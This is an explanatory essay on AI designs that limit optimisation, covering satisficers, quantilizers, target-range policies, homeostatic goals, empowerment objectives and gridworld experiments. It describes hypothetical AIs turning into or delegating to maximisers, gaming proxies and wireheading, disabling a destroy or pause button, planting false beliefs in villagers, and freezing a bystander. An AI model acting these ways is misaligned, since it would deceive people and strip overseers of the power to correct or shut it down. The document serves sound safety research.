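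A reader called BruceyB supplied a case in which a satisficer can reach its level only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer whose level is an expected 9 paperclips, is a contestant on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she will get 10 if she refuses them. She would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. If she becomes a maximiser before the toss, she will hold out for 10, which raises her expected total to 9.

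Sally would not have to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy at the start and stick to it. She would plan to refuse the 9, but she would then be behaving like a maximiser. Another reader objected that an agent whose utility stops rising at 9 gains nothing from becoming an unlimited maximiser. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function, so it would still seek more certainty, as the agent in the water example does.

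The two kinds of agent also treat gambles differently. Armstrong's satisficer, which only has to reach its target level on average, would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because that gamble yields ten paperclips on average. An agent whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips would refuse the gamble and make nine.

Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer may become or build a maximiser, not that it will. An agent with an easy, harmless plan that meets its target has no need to do either. How often it would choose a dangerous plan depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, which the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify.

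*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies how agents choose when power makes more outcomes available. In its simplest example, the video-game character Pac-Man can die at once by meeting a ghost, or survive and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is best in two of them, so a maximiser survives in the other four. Whenever death is best, swapping its utility with that of either fruit makes survival best.

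The general theorem does not require an agent to maximise. Roughly, suppose that every setting that leads an agent to give up its options has n different rearrangements that lead it to keep them, and that no two settings share a rearrangement. Then at least n times as many settings favour keeping options as favour giving them up. Turner and Tadepalli call this power-seeking, because an agent that survives can still reach many outcomes. The accompanying post, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, lists satisficers among the designs the results cover.

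A lower standard does not remove the tendency, because the tendency comes from the number of outcomes that survival makes possible. In the Pac-Man example, a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 survives two-thirds of the time, averaged over the six assignments. So does a maximiser, and so does an agent that ignores utility and picks any outcome at random. Similarly, if 900 of the 1,000 plans that would supply the town with water involved seizing something, a satisficer choosing among them at random would seize something nine times out of ten.

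But these are counts of possible settings, and engineers do not choose settings at random. They also test systems and discard those that behave badly. Staying alive in a maze is very different from taking control of a country, and Turner and Tadepalli describe their warning about AI taking power from humanity as speculation. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* argues that the theorems are too weak to support such a warning. The theorems do show that aiming for less is not enough to make an agent avoid power.

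### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is a design for choosing among good options. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper summarised in *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Engineers start with a base distribution over actions, such as how often people would take each action in the same situation. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative frequencies of the base distribution. If that distribution is based on people, the quantilizer imitates them when q = 1 and comes closer to picking the best thing they might do as q shrinks towards 0.

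Quantilizing limits the expected harm from anything the utility function leaves out. A 0.1-quantilizer discards nine-tenths of the base distribution and makes the remaining actions ten times as likely, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as before. In general, if people would take an action with probability D, a q-quantilizer takes it with probability at most D/q. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so it is at most 1/q times the expected harm of imitating people. The bound holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, including one nobody has thought of.

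Suppose people's plans for supplying water have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one plan in a million is a violent seizure.

| Agent | Average score | Highest possible chance of a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates people (q = 1) | 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 95 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 99.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Maximiser | 100 | Certain, if a seizure scores highest |

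Mild selection brings most of the improvement, while the bound on risk keeps rising in proportion to 1/q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a formula for the worst case. If the effects left out of the score can only be bad, and people's own plans lose at most k points to them on average, then a q-quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. With k = 0.5, this guarantees 49.5 for imitation, 90 for the 0.1-quantilizer and 49.5 for the 0.01-quantilizer. The guarantee is highest at q = 0.1, so in this case there is an ideal amount of optimisation.

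The guarantee depends on the omitted effects being only bad, or at least on there being a limit to how good they can be. Suppose half of people's plans do 1,000 points of unmeasured good and the other half do 1,000 points of unmeasured harm. The average is zero, but the top tenth might contain only harmful plans. Carey shows that only imitation has a guarantee when omitted effects can be good or bad without limit. MIRI likewise warns that quantilizers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

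Repeated choices weaken the bound too. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes three decisions separately, a sequence of choices that people would make one time in a billion can become a thousand times as likely. Operators can also undo the protection without meaning to. Suppose only one plan in 10,000 would cure a disease, and half of the plans that would cure it are dangerous. If the operators keep running the system until it proposes a cure, they will get a dangerous plan half the time.

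MIRI suggests that quantilizers can avoid Armstrong's problem, because building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize. If people would hand a task to an uncontrolled maximiser one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most one time in 10,000. This protection comes entirely from the base distribution. Turner's list of power-seeking designs includes quantilizers whose base distribution treats every possible plan as equally likely, since bizarre plans that people would rarely choose are then as likely as any other.

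In a comment on its newsletter, Forethought calls training a quantilizer an open problem. It contrasts quantilizers with risk-averse AIs, which can still maximise expected utility because they value each additional unit of resources less than the last.

### Policies that aim at a target range

Another way to stop an agent from pushing a quantity ever higher is to specify the range that quantity should end up in. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm for this. Users specify a set of acceptable values, which can cover several quantities at once. For example, they might ask an agent to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

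*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a report from the same project, explains a simpler version with a single target. An agent can stay at home, walk to a market, which always gets it there in time, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy three apples or six. The agent first works out the lowest and highest average number of apples that each choice allows. These are 3 and 6 for walking, 2 and 4 for public transport, and both 0 for staying at home.

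Suppose the target is an average of 3 apples. The agent may take public transport, because 3 lies between 2 and 4. If it reaches the market, it has to average 4.5 apples there to make up for the times it arrives too late, so it buys three or six with equal probability. When no single action fits the target, the agent chooses at random between one that would fall short and one that would overshoot. It sets itself a new target after each step. If its model of the world is correct and the target is achievable, the average will match the target exactly.

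A satisficer asked for at least three apples could still buy as many as possible, but this agent would miss its target if it did. It could still produce extreme results that average out to the target, for example by staying at home half the time and buying six apples the other half. The project warns that an agent with a target for the Earth's average temperature could randomise between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. In the water example, a target of exactly 0.99 rules out choosing the seizure with certainty, but the agent could meet the target by tossing a coin between the seizure and a plan that works with probability 0.9801.

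The safety of this approach therefore depends on how the agent chooses among policies that meet the target. Usually very few policies maximise a quantity, but many give it a moderate average. The researchers want to use that freedom to select policies that vary less, change the environment less or avoid unusual behaviour. The approach relies mostly on these criteria to exclude policies that cause ice ages, and it is not yet clear that general criteria can recognise every kind of harm. The researchers also assume that engineers write the decision procedure rather than letting it emerge from training, so the approach would not apply directly to a single large neural network that learns how to act.

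### Several homeostatic goals at once

Roland Pihlakas argues that AI systems should have several goals like those that keep an animal alive. An animal needs food, water, warmth and company, and too much of any of them can be as harmful as too little. He suggests giving each need a homeostatic reward, which falls with the square of the distance from a target, and combining the rewards in a weighted sum.

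Suppose an agent has two equally weighted needs, each with a target of 10, and they stand at 9 and 4. Raising the first to 10 reduces the total penalty by 1, while raising the second to 5 reduces it by 11. The agent will therefore attend to the more neglected need first. Raising the first need to 11 would be as bad as leaving it at 9. Once both needs reach 10 and stay there, the agent has nothing left to do.

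Such an agent has less reason to sacrifice everything for one quantity, and squaring penalises large failures especially heavily. In the traffic example, with a speed target of 2, it would not keep sacrificing quiet for speed beyond that target. But it would still ignore quiet unless someone had listed it among the agent's needs.

Uncertainty can also give a homeostatic agent a reason to control its surroundings more tightly, just as the water agent has a reason to seek more certainty. Suppose an agent should keep a building at 20 degrees, and the temperature alternates between 19 and 21. The average temperature is right, but the average penalty is 1. Sealing the windows and locking people out might reduce the variation to a tenth of a degree and the penalty to 0.01. Pihlakas would include goals such as disturbing the environment as little as possible, which would make such control less attractive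 if engineers could measure disturbance well enough.

Critics object that a satisfied agent can still delegate. They imagine an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It would not itself bother to build a fortress around the bin. But it could rent a server, copy its own program and remove the part that makes effort unpleasant. The copy would then work without rest to raise the probability of 100 paperclips from 99.99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent. The original would get a small benefit for almost no effort.

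Pihlakas accepts that this could happen, but replies that delegating does not relieve the main agent of responsibility for what the copy does. He adds that a properly designed copy would keep the original's other goals in mind and would see diminishing returns in building ever thicker walls. He regards homeostasis as only one requirement for a safe system.

The reply works if the original agent's goals cover the effects of its copies. An agent that must account for all the land and electricity its copy uses, and all the disruption it causes, would gain very little from a slightly safer bin of paperclips. Legal responsibility would not be enough, since it deters only an agent that cares about the penalty. Delegation raises the same problem as the charge on resources, which is whether engineers can count what an agent uses through others.

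### What limited optimisation costs in performance

All of these designs can score lower than a maximiser would. Google DeepMind judged in 2025 that limiting optimisation reduces performance too much. This is a serious objection even if the loss is moderate, because a company that limits its systems may lose customers to one that does not.

How much a quantilizer loses depends on how scores are distributed. In the table for quantilizers, replacing the 0.01-quantilizer with a maximiser raises the average score by only 0.5 points. But suppose that one plan in a million is a breakthrough worth 10,000 points. A maximiser always finds it, while the 0.01-quantilizer chooses it one time in 10,000 and so gains only about 1 point from it on average. The objection is strongest in fields such as research, where a few rare ideas are worth far more than the rest. Some of those fields also need limits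 least, because people can check the result. For example, a mathematical proof that passes a computer check is correct however hard the system searched for it.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) suggests that a quantilizing agent may give up a large amount of recorded reward and still often do better by the true measure. The paper considers wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own sensors to record a high reward. A quantilizing agent is less likely to do this if wireheading takes a rare and deliberate sequence of actions.

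Carey tested this on three simulated tasks, comparing agents trained to maximise a proxy with quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations. In one, the proxy for walking well was how far a one-legged robot leaned forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball player earned points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on the true measure in all three tasks.

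A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation on the walking task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car out of a valley. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. The tests therefore support limiting the optimisation of a poor proxy, but they do not show that quantilizing is the best way to limit it.

MIRI describes a version of quantilizing that lets developers restrict a system's impact only in a chosen domain. For example, a company could let a system search freely for a faster algorithm while limiting how the system acquires computers to run it.

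## Objectives that reward an AI for increasing human power

Caps, quantilizers and target ranges all limit how far an AI pursues its objective. Some researchers have instead looked for a quantity that people would be glad to see an AI increase, and one candidate is people's power to shape what happens. An AI with this objective would only have to put people in a better position to get what they want, without needing to know what that is.

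### Klyubin's measure of empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed "empowerment" as a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence the future. They based it on channel capacity, a concept from information theory. The capacity of a telephone line, for example, is the most information a sender can get through it. In empowerment, the agent is the sender, its action A is the signal sent, and the later state of the world S′ is the signal received. The mutual information between A and S′ is how much knowing one reveals about the other, and empowerment is the highest value this can take over all the ways the agent could vary its actions.

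Someone with eight buttons that open eight different doors has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If all eight buttons open the same door, the person has zero bits. Unreliable buttons give less empowerment, so two buttons that each open the other's door one time in ten give about 0.53 bits instead of 1. Empowerment does not depend on what the person hopes to find behind the doors.

Klyubin and his colleagues suggested that seeking such influence helps living things survive. For example, a bacterium surrounded by sugar lives longer and can reach more places, and a person with more money has more options. They first measured an agent's influence on what it would later sense. A mirror can increase this influence without giving the agent any power over the world, and later researchers have often measured influence on the state of the world instead.

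### Cannell's case for maximising human empowerment

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argued that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values, because it "simply needs to empower us". He relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals seek the same means, such as money, knowledge and survival. This convergence is a standard reason to fear a powerful AI that pursues its own empowerment. Cannell would keep most of that AI's design but have it maximise people's empowerment instead of its own. It would then seek health, wealth and knowledge for people, as a selfish AI would for itself.

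He adds that human values will change over the centuries, so an AI that locked in today's values could do lasting damage. Power would stay useful whatever people came to want. Rawls argued for primary goods in much the same way, but he did not propose maximising them without limit.

Cannell states the claim as a mathematical limit. A person who gives value t years away a weight of βᵗ, where β is below 1, becomes more patient as β approaches 1. As this happens, Cannell expects the plans that maximise the person's empowerment to approach the plans that maximise whatever the person values.

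This is plausible for the early steps of a plan. Someone who wants to build a hospital and someone who wants to build a casino both start by raising money. But their plans must diverge when they spend it, and an AI that maximises empowerment has no reason to spend it. Suppose that a fortune grows by 5 per cent a year, that its owner can spend it only once, and that each dollar does the same amount of good. If the owner's annual discount factor, β, is above about 0.95, waiting another year is always better, so the owner never builds anything.

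### Objections to maximising empowerment

Charlie Steiner raised this problem in reply to the essay, writing that an AI that only wants him to be powerful would not want him to do things with his power, because he might use it up. Cannell agreed that his own objective favours saving over spending. He suggested using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, which explains the "almost" in his title.

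Another reader doubted that anyone could set the boundary between the two, because the AI would neglect the future if it came too early and never let people spend their money if it came too late. The reader also cited an experiment in which a computer assistant with too strong an empowerment term kept a simulated spacecraft hovering when its pilot wanted to land. Cannell replied that the game was too short to test his claim, since a craft with limited fuel would have to land to keep any options.

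JenniferRM, a reader, imagined spending 500 years climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and then deciding to die. Cannell accepted that an AI concerned only with her empowerment would not want her to die, but he thought this counted in the proposal's favour. In his example, a cosmic ray gives a happy man called Bob a small brain tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted an AI to intervene, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure.

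Bob's case is persuasive because a tumour causes his wish to die, and curing the tumour would remove the wish. JenniferRM described a considered decision at the end of a very long life, so there is nothing to cure. Sleep raises a milder version of the problem. The AI would let people sleep as long as they needed it to function the next day, but it would have a reason to eliminate that need, even for people who enjoy sleeping.

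The AI might also change what people want. Steiner argued that too many of the ways a person's values can change lead to a desire for power. An AI could make people more powerful by persuading or rewriting them to want only power. Cannell replied that the AI would have to preserve a person's identity, since otherwise it would be empowering someone else. Steiner answered that identity would then only limit the AI's search, and it would still look for the most power-hungry person who counted as the same person.

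One reader pointed out that a person can have empowerment by this measure without having any way to bring about a future they would like. An AI could force a person to sit at a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. If the box has 1,024 levers, each leading to a different future, the person has 10 bits of empowerment, even though they do not know which lever does what.

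One reader who liked the proposal still wanted people to have something to strive for, and compared being given power to playing a video game that makes the player invincible. An AI could leave some challenges for people to meet unaided, but those challenges would feel different if everyone knew they could ask for help at any time. Dworkin similarly argued that having an option changes a person's situation whether or not they take it.

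A better formula could fix the problem with the encrypting box, but it could not by itself remove the AI's reluctance to let people spend their power or end their lives, because any objective that counts power only as a gain will favour keeping it.

### One person's power as the number of goals within reach

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) replaces influence over the world with the ability to attain goals, an idea taken from Sen. The AI has a list of goals that a person might have and a model of how the person would behave if they had each one. Each goal is a set of states of the world in which it counts as attained. The AI does not know or guess what a particular person wants.

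The first step is to calculate a person's capability C to attain each goal. C is 1 if the goal is already attained. Otherwise it equals a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, times the average value of C one step later. If γ is 0.9, C is 0.81 for a goal that the person will certainly reach in two steps, and 0.45 for one that they have a 50% chance of reaching in the next step and will otherwise never reach. C only has to meet modest requirements, such as being zero exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal. Several formulas would meet them, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

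The second step combines these numbers into the person's individual power:

I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all possible goals)

The exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. The table uses that value and ignores delay.

| What the person can do | Sum of C² | Power I |
|---|---|---|
| Attain either of 2 goals for certain | 2 | 1 bit |
| Attain any of 8 goals for certain | 8 | 3 bits |
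| Attain any of 4 goals with probability 1/2 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Pull one of 1,024 levers without knowing what they do | 1/1,024 | −10 bits |

The encrypting box, which scored 10 bits on Klyubin's measure, now scores −10. One reason for setting ζ at 2 is that a person who can choose any of k outcomes with certainty should score as far above zero as a person who gets one of k outcomes by pure chance scores below it. In the full theory, individual power doesn't fall below zero, because the present state of the world always counts as a possible goal that the person has already attained.

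Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms:

- Only the values of C matter, whichever goals they belong to.
- Raising any of them always raises power.
- Adding a goal that the person cannot attain changes nothing.
- Moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power.
- Reducing every C by the same proportion does not change which of two situations gives more power.
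- The power a person has in two unrelated parts of life adds up.

Under a further axiom, a goal with the same C in two situations does not affect how the situations compare. The preference for reliable goals requires ζ to be greater than 1. The rule for unrelated parts of life leads to the logarithm. For example, someone with 8 options at work (3 bits) and 4 at home (2 bits) has 32 combinations, or 5 bits, so the bits add when the options multiply.

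The first axiom is the hardest to accept. It implies that a person who can choose only among 100 flavours of toothpaste has more power (6.6 bits) than a person who can choose only among 50 careers (5.6 bits). Heitzig and Potham recognise that the list of goals may divide some kinds of goal more finely than others. They suggest, among other things, treating each possible state of the world as a single goal, but differences in toothpaste would still multiply the number of states. They also suggest giving more weight to goals that people are likely to have. This would help with the toothpaste, but the AI would then have to learn what people want, which the measure was meant to avoid.

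### Adding up the power of many people

Experiments have shown that an AI that empowers one user can take power away from bystanders, so the objective has to cover everyone the AI affects. Heitzig and Potham sum a contribution of −2^(−ξI) from each person, where I measures the person's power and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the objective penalises inequality. For someone who can attain n goals for certain, I is log₂ n, so with ξ = 2 the contribution is −1/n².

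| Goals within reach | Power I | Contribution when ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | −1 |
| 2 | 1 bit | −0.25 |
| 4 | 2 bits | −0.0625 |
| 8 | 3 bits | −0.0156 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | −0.00000095 |

More power always increases a person's contribution to the objective, so no one reaches a threshold or a point of satiation. But the gains shrink, because each person's contribution has a ceiling of zero. The first bit of power adds 0.75, the second 0.1875 and the third about 0.047. The rule applies a form of the priority view to power instead of welfare.

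Two axioms account for the ceiling and the shape of the curve. The first is that adding an infinitely powerful person must leave the total unchanged, so that the AI concentrates on people who lack power. The second can be either that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one counts as an improvement, or that some losses to one person cannot be offset by any gain to an equally powerful person.

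With ξ = 2, no gain to three people who have 1 bit each can make up for reducing a fourth person from 1 bit to 0. The four start with a total of −1. After the loss, the fourth person alone contributes −1, and the other three still contribute something below zero, however powerful they become, so the total is below −1.

The guarantee weakens as the number of other people grows. With four others, the total starts at −1.25, and the AI could make up for the loss by raising each of the four above 2 bits. With a million others at 1 bit each, raising each by about two-millionths of a bit would be enough. As in Crisp's chocolates example, enough small gains can outweigh a person's last real choice. People who are already powerful can add less to the total, but gains to 800,000 people with 10 bits each could still outweigh the loss.

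A larger ξ gives stronger protection. At ξ = 33, no gain to eight billion others with 1 bit each could compensate for the loss of one person's last bit. But the AI would then give the least powerful person nearly absolute priority, and might spend almost all available resources on someone they can't help much. Heitzig and Potham (2025) suggested ξ = 1 in an earlier version of the theory, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. This value protects a person's last bit only against gains to one other person. In the later paper, they concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

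The best plan also depends on how much it costs to help each person. In the council's case, suppose that each point of mobility stands for one goal that a resident can attain, and that B costs four times as much to help as A. With ξ = 2 and a budget of 12, the best plan brings A to about 9.1 and B to about 5.7. B gets most of the money but still falls just short of the threshold of 6.

Each person contributes a negative amount to the total, so adding a person can never improve it. If people who died dropped out of the sum, their deaths would improve it. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by working with a fixed set of people, but they expect problems of population ethics in larger settings. A view that aims to minimise the number of people who lack enough has a similar difficulty, because an empty world would meet that aim perfectly.

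### Why the ceiling does not make the AI stop

The remaining steps combine power over time and across uncertain outcomes in a similar way. The AI prefers steady power to power that rises and falls. With the parameters set to 1 and little discounting, 2 bits today and 2 tomorrow incur a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, whereas 0 bits today and 4 tomorrow incur 1 + 0.0625 = 1.0625. The AI also avoids gambles. Leaving one person with 2 bits for certain has a penalty of 0.25, while an even chance of 0 bits or unlimited power has a penalty of at least 0.5. The AI would therefore refuse the gamble however large the prize, whereas an agent that valued each extra bit less, but with no upper limit on the total value, would accept if the prize were large enough.

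The ceiling does not weaken the AI's incentive to pursue gains that everyone shares. Total power at a given moment is P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI)), where the logarithm turns the contributions back into bits. If everyone gains one bit, P rises by ξ, whether they started with 1 bit or 100. In the simplest case, the AI therefore has as much reason to provide that gain in a rich society as in a poor one. The formula restrains the AI from trading one person's power against another's or gambling with it, but sets no level at which people have enough power.

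Heitzig and Potham mention another use of the same measure that would set such a level. The AI could pursue some other task, such as helping its user, and take only actions that are not expected to reduce long-term human power below its present level. It would have no instruction to increase that power. But sometimes no action meets the condition. After an earthquake, for example, everything the AI could do might leave people with less power than they had before.

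### The best number of options to offer

Klyubin's measure is highest when people have as many options as possible, but Heitzig and Potham's peaks at a limited number because people make mistakes. In their model, a person chooses among k options, each of which attains a different goal. The option they want has a weight of e^β, where β measures how reliably they choose, and every other option has a weight of 1. They therefore pick the option they want with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), and their power is greatest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

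For β = 3 and ζ = 2, e^β is about 20 and the best number of options is 19.

| Options | Chance of picking the one wanted | Power I | Klyubin's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 bits | 2.3 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.4 bits | 10 bits |

The right-hand column assumes a person who never makes mistakes when choosing. With the supposedly best number of options, a real person gets what they want only about half the time, which many people would find unsatisfactory. A larger ζ gives more weight to reliability and lowers the best number, to about 10 at ζ = 3. More careful choosers do well with more options, and at β = 5 the best number is 147.

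The peak limits how many options the AI should present at once, which is different from how many a person should have. If the AI sorts 100 options into ten groups of ten, the person makes two easier choices. They get each one right 69 per cent of the time, and their power rises to about 4.5 bits, nearly twice what the best single list gives them. An AI could also teach people to choose more reliably. The model therefore supports organising choices well much more strongly than it supports the idea that anyone can have too much agency.

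### Orders, pause buttons and self-protection

The measure also partly answers the objection that an empowering AI would never let people use their power. An AI that refused every irreversible order would leave people unable to achieve the goals behind those orders, so it would score lower on the measure. Heitzig and Potham show that their AI would ask for confirmation and then obey. Suppose a person gives the wrong order, or the wrong reply, one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. If the AI obeys at once, the person's capability to get the result they want is 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.96, and asking for two lowers it slightly.

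The AI would also make binding promises, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. The 2025 paper builds this in by having the AI assume that people expect it to take the worst action it has not ruled out. This assumption is meant to give the AI a reason to label its buttons correctly and commit itself to following orders, rather than to be realistic.

The answer on self-harm is less reassuring. The means to harm oneself add an option now but may reduce one's power later. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect the AI to provide the means only if it believes that the person will probably not use them. If JenniferRM wanted to die, the AI would probably not give her the means.

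They also examine two buttons, one that pauses the AI and one that destroys it. A working button adds to a person's power because it gives them another choice, but pressing it deprives them of the AI's help. In most cases the AI would disable the destroy button, since pressing it would end that help permanently. It would leave the pause button working unless people were too likely to press either button or relied too heavily on the AI's help.

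Whether the AI keeps the pause button working depends on how likely a pause is and how much the AI's help is worth. If the help is worth d bits, losing it multiplies the penalty by 2ᵈ, while a working pause button halves the penalty. With the parameters set to 1, the AI keeps the button working if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1/(2ᵈ − 1). This limit is 1 in 7 for help worth 3 bits and about 1 in 1,000 for help worth 10. The paper's example gives a limit of about 1 in 11 for 10 bits, but its appendix raises the number of bits to a power at this point, whereas its main formulas raise 2 to the number of bits.

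On either calculation, the AI becomes less willing to keep the pause button working as people depend on it more. An AI that overestimated the value of its help might also disable the button people would need to correct it. Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing dependence by making the AI plan as if it might break down or turn against people at any time.

### Misleading people, and why to maximise only softly

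Heitzig and Potham warn that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another. For example, during a drought, each household in a village might be willing to save water if it expected the others to, but expect them to waste it. The AI could tell every household that its neighbours are already saving. If they believed it, the well would last and everyone could attain more of their goals.

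Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call this undesirable, because it happens only when it increases human power as they measure it. But the villagers are acting on a story the AI made up, so they have less control over their decision even though they get more of what they want. Someone who values agency as authorship of one's own life would count that as a loss. Penalising the AI for differences between what people believe about others' behaviour and what its own model predicts might remedy this.

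The AI might also gain more power than the people it serves. For example, it could do research and share all its findings, but be the only one able to understand some of them. People would gain power but still fall further behind the AI.

Heitzig and Potham recommend maximising the measure only softly, because the AI's model of the world may be wrong and the measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. The AI chooses among its actions at random, but favours those that lead to more long-term human power. If one action is worth one bit more than another, the AI is 2^β times as likely to choose it, where β now describes how strongly the AI maximises. The action is twice as likely at β = 1 and 1,024 times as likely at β = 10.

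Soft maximisation protects less than a quantilizer does, because it doesn't limit how much more likely a high score can make an action. If the AI overrates a harmful action by 10 bits, then even at β = 1 the error makes that action 1,024 times as likely relative to the others. Lowering β reduces this effect, but also makes the AI less likely to choose actions that really help.

The evidence so far consists of proofs about small models. Heitzig and Potham present their predictions about misleading people, following social norms and sharing resources as hypotheses and do not analyse them formally. They call for independent researchers to look for failures, including AIs that adopt convenient but inaccurate models of how people behave.

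### Human agency in OpenAI's Model Spec

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update adds a default of supporting human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

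OpenAI's Model Spec presents agency as a value to weigh in judging how to act. The word "strengthening" might suggest a quantity that a model should keep increasing, but the Spec gives no unit for agency, such as bits, and no formula for adding it up across people. OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of its approach. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgment where instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. An earlier explanation, *our approach to the model spec*, says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that models should not pursue it autonomously. A model that set out to maximise human power across the world would come close to pursuing that goal autonomously.

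The Spec also treats agency as a limit on how a model may help. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage stating that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A user who asks for help with an angry email may regret sending it. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's later view as a decision the user has already made. Cannell's defence of saving Bob relies on this kind of prediction.

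The two approaches differ most clearly over shutdown. Heitzig and Potham's AI would usually disable its destroy button because people would lose power without the AI. Mowshowitz reports that the Spec requires models to support oversight, correction and attempts to shut them down. This requirement does not depend on how much power people would lose without the model.

A principle that isn't quantified gives less guidance when values conflict or when helping one person gain control makes another lose it. Heitzig and Potham's formula always gives an answer in these cases, though the answer depends on the chosen goals and on ξ. Mowshowitz describes the Spec's five values as good but often in conflict, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do in hard cases.

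## Experiments with agents trained to maximise or to stop at enough

Heitzig and Potham worked out on paper how their AI would behave. Other researchers have run experiments, training agents in small simulated worlds or giving language models simple numerical tasks. Some of these agents maximise one person's control over events, while others have rewards with a ceiling, a target or a minimum standard.

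### An assistant that maximises one person's control

When an assistant gives its user more control, people nearby may lose some. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and bystander each walk towards a goal square, score a point when they reach it, and then get a new goal. They cannot walk through boxes. The generated layouts start with boxes next to the user, so the assistant has something to clear away.

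The assistant's reward is the user's empowerment, a measure of how much the user's actions can influence what happens next. Yang and colleagues estimate it by simulating each possible first move many times and recording where the user is three steps later. Boxes around the user lower the estimate, because blocked moves all leave the user in the same square. This version treats all moves as equally likely, whereas Klyubin's original measure uses whichever mix of moves carries the most information.

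The assistant learns through PPO, a standard trial-and-error algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. The researchers don't use the bystander's empowerment in training. Afterwards, they average it over whole episodes and compare the result with the average in the same layout under their reference policy, in which the assistant acts at random. If the bystander has less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the random one, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

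The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach their current goal. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
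| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made little difference when the assistant could only push or pull nearby boxes, but a large difference when it could do more. In one layout that the researchers examined closely, an assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. They suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. An assistant maximising empowerment has less to gain from freezing anyone, but only because the calculation of empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

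The assistant also harmed the bystander in other ways. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it made a narrow gap with boxes and stood in it. In a third, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

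Whether the third case counts as harm depends on the reference policy. An assistant that did nothing would also have left the bystander in the corner, whereas one that moves boxes at random will sometimes free them by accident. The reference policy also affects the last row of the table. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes freeze the bystander, so the 27 per cent measured against it may understate the harm compared with leaving the bystander alone.

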